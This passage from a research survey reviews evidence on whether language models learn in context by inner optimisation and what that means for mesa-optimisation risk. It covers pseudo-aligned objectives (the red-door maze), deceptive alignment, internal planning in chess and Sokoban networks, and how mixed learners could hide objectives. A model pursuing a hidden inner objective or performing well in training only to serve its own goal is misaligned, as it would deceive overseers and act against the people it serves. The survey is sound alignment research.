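Deutch and colleagues then tested models with random weights, which cannot learn in context. Across five datasets, the corrected cosine averaged about 0.09 for trained and untrained models alike. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention weights, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15. Most of the similarity exists before training, so it cannot be evidence that training produced an optimiser.

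They also noted that each layer in a forward pass depends only on earlier layers, while in ordinary fine-tuning the gradient for a layer also depends on later ones. When they updated each layer using only a prediction read from that layer, the corrected cosine rose from 0.10 to 0.17. The similarity was still low, and they caution that the increase may have irrelevant causes.

These results count against the claim that a prompt acts like fine-tuning of the language model itself. The constructions by von Oswald and colleagues require only a small model inside the activations, which the forward pass fits to the context. Deutch and colleagues draw the same distinction and criticise the stronger claim.

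### Order sensitivity and output distributions

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) challenged both claims in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, starting with the order of the demonstrations. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. The researchers gave the language model LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations of a news-classification task in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more across orders than those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples, even when the fine-tuning method was sensitive to order.

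This is good evidence against batch gradient descent, but an inner learner under a causal mask can be sensitive to order. In the stacked construction that Ding and colleagues analyse, for example, the pairs 8 → 4 and 4 → 4 give a multiplier of 1.0, but reversing their order gives 0.5.

Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting with those after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only one layer's value matrix, chosen as a guess at where an inner model might be. The prompted and fine-tuned lists overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. However, most pairs of fine-tuned copies with different training settings also had little overlap, so overlap can be low even when the learning method is the same. Fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over at most eight examples, and the researchers attribute its poor accuracy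 to overfitting.

They also argue from the density of LLaMA's weights. In a model of that size, the hand-built construction would have key and query matrices with more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's own matrices are much denser. But rotating the coordinates of the activations can fill in those zeros without changing what the construction computes, so dense matrices don't rule out the algorithm.

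Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis and acknowledged that they could not search every subset of weights for an inner model. Six months later, *From Words to Numbers* (2024) still called the question a topic of debate.

### A prompt as a small weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an exact way to treat a prompt as a weight update, without removing the softmax. Consider an attention layer followed by an MLP block whose first matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for the current token without the context, and a + δ the output with it. The matrix turns this into W(a + δ). Without the context, the result would be the same if the matrix were W + ΔW, where

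ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

In one dimension, let W = 3, a = 2 and δ = 0.5. The context raises the result from 6 to 7.5, as would changing the weight from 3 to 3.75. With larger matrices, many weight changes would have the same effect, and this formula gives the smallest. Every row of ΔW is a multiple of a, so the update has rank one. It also depends on the current token, so each new query needs its own update. The network behaves as if its weights had changed, but it never computes ΔW.

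Adding context tokens one at a time gives a sequence of weights, and Dherin and colleagues show that each change has the form of a gradient step. They also point out that any sequence of weights can be written this way. For example, a gradient step of size 1 on the loss −0.75w moves a weight from 3 to 3.75, and another on the loss 0.55w moves it to 3.2, but we chose each loss to produce a step we already knew.

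The identity holds for any weights, including random ones, and for recurrent networks as well as Transformers. It therefore cannot be evidence that training produced an optimiser, since it would also hold for a network that had learned a lookup table. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) later generalised the result, but the general version also cannot distinguish a network that learned an optimiser from one that did not.

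Better evidence would come from properties of the update that only some networks have. In a Transformer trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues found that the implicit updates reduced the test error much as fine-tuning did, and that the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. Given the results of Deutch and colleagues, this comparison needs an untrained network as a control.

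Another of their experiments comes closer to testing for an inner learner. They looked for one fixed update that could replace the context for every query. In a one-layer Transformer trained on linear regression, an update fitted to as many as 100 queries also worked well on new ones. We would expect this if the context determined a single rule that the network applied to any input. But the evidence for such a learner was already strongest for linear regression, and they have yet to show the same result for text.

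### Induction heads and function vectors

Interventions in language models have provided better evidence for other mechanisms, such as the function vector, a task vector that researchers extract from attention heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified these vectors in GPT-J and other models, and *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) explains the procedure.

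To find the function vector for a task such as naming a country's capital, researchers average each attention head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the task. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the demonstrations are wrong, and replace one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts. A head scores highly if this makes the correct capital more probable. The function vector is the sum of the averages from the highest-scoring heads. Adding it to the residual stream on an unrelated prompt makes the model perform the task.

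When the task is to name capitals, this mechanism fits the retrieval hypothesis. A model cannot work out the capital of Germany by fitting a rule to the capitals of France and Spain, so it must have stored that fact during training. The demonstrations only indicate which stored fact to retrieve. For a numerical rule, a function vector could instead carry a fitted parameter, since task vectors in small models can support generalisation as well as memorisation.

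More than one set of heads can carry the vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads by how far their outputs on a task deviated from a predicted average. On one task, this method and the original one had only two of ten selected heads in common, yet the best vector from each set scored 0.40. We therefore could not determine how many learners a model contains by counting the heads that can carry a task signal.

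The main rival explanation is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues proposed as a major mechanism for in-context learning in general. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two explanations in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, selecting the top 2% of heads of each type. The two groups did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others.

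They then ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and tested the models on 19 language tasks with ten demonstrations each. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models. Because many heads score fairly high on both measures, they also ablated induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads intact. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads did.

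The result depends on how in-context learning is defined. Yin and Steinhardt also used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with over 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more by this measure, although their lead shrank as models grew. This makes sense because a long text contains many names and phrases to copy, while the answers in the few-shot tasks did not appear in the prompt.

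The few-shot comparison is partly circular because researchers identify function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by testing the heads on tasks they had not used to select them. Their observations during training suggest that function-vector heads and induction heads are related. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and later changed, but the reverse never happened. They speculate that induction heads help the more complex function-vector mechanism to form.

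These experiments show that a language model uses the context in at least two ways, and how much each matters depends on the task. Neither requires an error that shrinks over successive steps. But the few-shot tests mostly required the models to recognise familiar relations between words, so they provide little evidence about whether the same models would fit a parameter to unfamiliar numerical data.

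### Several tasks in one prompt

A language model that mixes several learners might assign probability to several answers when a prompt contains several tasks. Xiong and colleagues, whose small GPT-2 model split its probability between two copying tasks, also tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B. One type of prompt contained 80 sums in random order, with 20 answers each in digits, English, French and Spanish. It ended with 91 + 83, so the model could write 174 in any of four ways. Another mixed copying the first number, copying the second and adding them. In all four sets of tasks, every model typically assigned noticeable probability to the answers for at least two tasks.

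The probabilities did not simply match the proportions of examples. On the sums, Llama gave more probability to answers in digits and Qwen to answers in English, while GPT-3.5 had no strong bias. When the tasks were to name a country's capital, name its continent or capitalise its name, GPT-3.5 had a strong bias towards naming the capital. When one of the tasks was to give the last letter of a word, none of the models gave that answer much probability, perhaps because the task was difficult for them.

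Xiong and colleagues describe the behaviour as a mixture that weights each task by its probability given the prompt, though they call this an oversimplification of how a language model works. The tasks need not correspond to separate learners. The model could produce the four ways of writing 174 by doing one addition and then being uncertain about which language to use. The prompts that mix copying with addition are better evidence of separate computations. But the model could copy and add before it read the prompt, so the result supports the idea that it retrieves and weights stored skills more than the idea that it mixes newly fitted rules.

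The researchers also found that weighted averages of task vectors could reproduce the effect. This suggests that the weighting can happen before the later layers compute the answers. In the mixtures of inner learners discussed earlier, by contrast, each learner makes a prediction and the gate then weights the predictions. The two arrangements can produce similar outputs, but changing one task's predicted answer inside the network would directly affect the output in proportion to that task's weight only in a mixture of inner learners.

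### Language models with a built-in solver

In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) built least squares into a language model by replacing attention with an improved version of the mesa-layer, which fits a linear model to the context at every position. The new version can train on many positions in parallel and gives less weight to older tokens, at a rate that depends on the text. It fits the linear model using up to 30 steps of the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver for linear equations.

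The researchers trained MesaNet models with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens, and compared them with Transformers and other recurrent models, which compress the context into a memory of fixed size. Their main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. At 1 billion parameters, MesaNet's average perplexity across six text collections was 13.79, slightly better than the 13.87 of the best competing recurrent design and roughly the same as the Transformer's.

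But the average combines different results from early and late in a text. MesaNet predicted better than the Transformer up to somewhere beyond the 512th token, and worse after that. In tests of recalling information from the context, MesaNet scored 41.8% and the Transformer 52.3%. With 100 demonstrations of how to unscramble words, MesaNet scored 10.1% and the Transformer 7.0%, but the Transformer was better at translation.

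MesaNet contains many inner learners by design, because every head in every mesa-layer solves its own least-squares problem and the layer adds up the results. Training determines the keys and values, and therefore what each head fits. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues connect this to mesa-optimisation, noting that training discovers the inner objectives but not the optimisers.

The learned problems also differ in difficulty. In each layer, the problems in one or two heads became more ill-conditioned as the text grew longer, while those in the other heads stayed easy to solve. When the researchers stopped the solver in each head once its solution was accurate enough, the average number of steps fell from 30 to about 9 without making the predictions noticeably worse.

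These results show that fitting linear models to the context helps predict text. Like the results for the original mesa-layer, they do not show that ordinary Transformers do such fitting. A built-in solver could help by making an existing computation more efficient or by adding one that the model would otherwise lack, and perplexity does not show which. The Transformer's advantage in recall suggests that it relies more on looking up individual tokens, since a fixed-size memory cannot store them all. It could still combine lookup with some kind of fitting.

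### What is still unknown

Small Transformers can either recognise stored patterns or learn from the prompt, which partly resolves the conflict between the two theories that *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* described in 2024. Work on function vectors has shown how demonstrations can call up a familiar task in language models, but not how a model handles a task it could not have stored.

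The earlier test, which patches a fitted multiplier from one numerical prompt into another, could address this directly in a language model. If the test worked for many arbitrary multipliers, such as 7.3, stored rules would be an unlikely explanation. To look for several learners, researchers could use prompts that fit two kinds of rule equally well and change each candidate fit separately.

Model size adds further uncertainty. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, which had 70 million parameters, function-vector and induction heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but in models with billions of parameters the two had very different effects. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the balance may differ again in the much larger models now in use.

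## What the findings say about misaligned inner objectives

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea of mesa-optimisers because they worried that training might produce a system that skilfully pursues an objective nobody chose. Research on inner learners supports some, but not all, of the steps in their argument.

### The argument from inner learners to risk

The argument needs four premises:

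1. Training can produce a network that optimises something when it runs.
2. This optimisation has an objective inside the network.
3. The objective can differ from the training loss.
4. The objective can concern the state of the world, and not only how well a model fits data.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the third premise with an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent whose objective is to reach something red will navigate competently to those objects instead of the doors. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective matches the training objective only on inputs like those in training.

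The first premise has the best support. A single linear attention layer trained on sequences computes something very close to a gradient step, although the evidence for deeper networks is less direct. The second premise holds in a weak sense. Researchers can work out from the layer's weights which error it reduces, but whether the network represents that error explicitly is part of the dispute over the word "optimiser". The small models provide one mild example of the third premise.

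The findings provide no support for the fourth. The learners found so far minimise prediction error on the context, so they adjust a rule to fit numbers already in the prompt. That objective does not depend on what happens after the network produces its output.

Even a system that performs explicit search might not have a stable goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

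### An objective that suits only the training data

A mild example of a misaligned inner objective appeared when von Oswald and colleagues gave few-shot regression prompts to networks trained on sequences. The networks had learned to pair each element with the next, so they also fitted false pairs that joined a target to the following, unrelated input.

In the earlier prompt 1, −1, −3, where the rule is y = −x, the correct multiplier, −1, has a total squared error of 16 on the neighbouring pairs, while the multiplier 1 has an error of 8. A learner that successfully minimises this error will therefore choose the wrong rule.

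This failure has the same structure as the one in the red-door maze. Fitting neighbouring pairs was a good way to predict the training sequences, but it no longer is when the prompt has a different format. The network fails mainly because neighbouring pairs are then the wrong thing to fit, rather than because it fits them poorly.

However, we could also say that the network's objective is still to predict the next element, but that it relies on a false assumption about where the data came from. The experiment doesn't distinguish a wrong objective from a wrong assumption. The mismatch was also easy to reduce by adding a trained token to the prompt. It leads only to a badly fitted matrix, whereas the risk argument concerns objectives that lead to harmful actions.

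### From fitting data to pursuing goals

In the forum discussion of the original gradient-descent result, David Dalrymple accepted that these learners are not consequentialists, which choose outputs for their effects on the world. He argued that the result still matters for deceptive alignment, where a model performs well in training only because doing so serves a different objective of its own. The results from small models counter the objection that training is unlikely to produce an internal optimiser at all, but they do not rule out that training favours optimisers that only fit data over those that pursue goals.

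Another commenter replied that most functions are perfectly safe to optimise. A more powerful least-squares solver, for example, only finds a better-fitting rule. The commenter added that if training never evaluates the real-world consequences of a model's outputs, it will probably produce a model that mimics the training data rather than one that searches for powerful new strategies. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced systems that learn by imitation would probably not cause human extinction. They rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

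The reply is convincing for the learners that researchers have found, but less so as a general claim about prediction, because some data come from people or programs that plan. To predict a strong chess player's moves, a network may have to work out what those moves would achieve. Dalrymple similarly predicted that someone would find consequentialist mesa-optimisers in Decision Transformers, which learn to produce actions from recorded behaviour and a desired level of reward.

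### Evidence for internal search

Searching through possible actions is different from fitting a rule to examples, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The forum post *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* proposed mazes as a simple setting for studying internal search because the structure of both the problem and its solutions is well understood.

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small GPT-style models by next-token prediction. Each sequence listed the open connections between cells, then the start, the target and the shortest path. Linear probes could reconstruct most of the maze from the activations at a single token. One attention head consistently attended to cells one step from the current position.

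The researchers trained one of their models only on mazes without forks. In mazes with forks, it reached the target 94.5% of the time, but only 37.5% of its paths respected the walls. This is probably not a case of pseudo-alignment, because the model also broke the rules in nearly half of the test mazes without forks, which suggests it had never learned them reliably.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained better models of the same kind, which solved about 95% of mazes. They found internal features that represented individual connections in the maze. When they switched on the feature for a connection that did not exist, the model often behaved as if it did. The models therefore use an internal map, but neither study identified a procedure that compares routes on it.

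A model can navigate well without planning a path. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) tested a Transformer that learns from rewards in its context while navigating grids and branching mazes. If the model planned a path, its choice of action should have depended on the states between its position and the goal. The researchers looked for signs of this dependence and also removed those states from the context. They concluded that the model did not rely on path planning.

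The evidence for look-ahead is stronger in chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the Transformer inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with an external tree search, but the researchers used the network alone, which chooses a move in one forward pass. The network was trained with supervised learning to match the results of tree searches run by an earlier model, so looking ahead internally could reduce its training loss.

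Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, then patched in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. Patching the square where the player's second move would land, in the tenth layer, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from patching any of the 61 squares not directly involved averaged 0.55. A probe could also identify the second move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

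These tests followed a single line of play, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead. Considering several lines is closer to search as Hubinger and colleagues define it, but they also require an explicit objective that ranks the alternatives.

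The clearest example of planning comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an agent that learned by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in model of the game. For each square, probes could read which way the agent would later push a box off it. Together these directions formed a plan, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets and changed when a route turned out to be blocked.

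Bush and colleagues then wrote different plans into the agent's activations. In levels with a short and a long route, they could make the agent take the long one in up to 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random changes at the same layer. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of a similar mechanism in the weights of another Sokoban network. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a planned route and erase its last steps, so an alternative can form.

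But these Sokoban agents are recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, and they learned from reward rather than prediction. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* had predicted that networks trained on mazes or chess would use heuristics instead of a repeated search procedure, but noted that more recurrent designs might behave differently. The Sokoban results fit that exception. A Transformer's fixed depth may restrict search less than its layer count suggests. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a Transformer with k layers that can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, or 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. The paper proves that gradient-based training can find this construction, but only with suitably chosen examples of step-by-step reasoning.

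Language models can plan over short distances. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model trained first to predict text and then fine-tuned as an assistant, writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, features for possible rhyming words were already active. Suppressing the feature for the planned word made the model write a line with a different ending. The planned word therefore influenced the words before it, but this kind of goal extends only to the end of a line. The experiment also doesn't show which stage of training produced the planning.

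These results make it more plausible that an inner objective could concern future states, at least within a game. They do not show that predicting ordinary text produces a system with lasting goals in the world.

### What changes if there are several learners

If a network contains one learner, identifying that learner's objective could help predict what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimiser to keep following its own objective when conditions change, because it computes its behaviour from that objective. A network with several learners may have no single objective.

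The chess network provides the closest test of how internal procedures compete for one output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move the network would choose after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed that look-ahead was still working, but in most cases the network ended up choosing a quieter move, often in place of a sacrifice.

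Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. When they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The tree search that supplies the training targets would have put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, on average, so the training objective was not the cause. In a general set of puzzles, the shifted network also solved about a third of those it had not previously solved at any layer, so the shift did more than uncover suppressed answers. Still, the experiment shows that finding a sound algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict its behaviour.

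A mixture of learners could create a similar problem in its gate. Suppose that two procedures propose outputs A and B and the network produces

y = gA + (1 − g)B

The output changes with the gate weight, g, at a rate of A − B. If A heads for doors and B heads for red objects, the two agree in every maze where the doors are the only red things. In those mazes A − B is zero, so the training loss provides no gradient for setting g. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, g determines where the agent goes. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. Real procedures would probably disagree on some training inputs, and training would then adjust g, but only for the kinds of disagreement that occur in those inputs.

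Inspecting each learner separately might not reveal the problem. For example, one procedure could plan a route to the left of an obstacle and another a route to the right, and the average of the two would hit it. Both objectives would be reasonable, but neither would describe the result. The gate can also be the only part that fits anything to the context, as in the Transformer that D'Angelo and Flammarion designed, so a search for objectives among the experts would miss what the gate does. These points are also inferences, since none of the experiments on mixtures involved learners with conflicting goals.

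However, a network can have several procedures without having several goals. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes a navigation model that seems to have two circuits. One quickly handles simple back-and-forth loops by reversing the last move, while the other builds an internal map over more layers. Both serve the same task, and on a simple loop they should give the same answer. To find out whether a network's procedures have different objectives, researchers would need inputs for which the procedures give different answers. They could train an agent in mazes with red doors, look for separate internal signals for doors and for the colour red, and change each signal in a maze where the door and the red are in different places.
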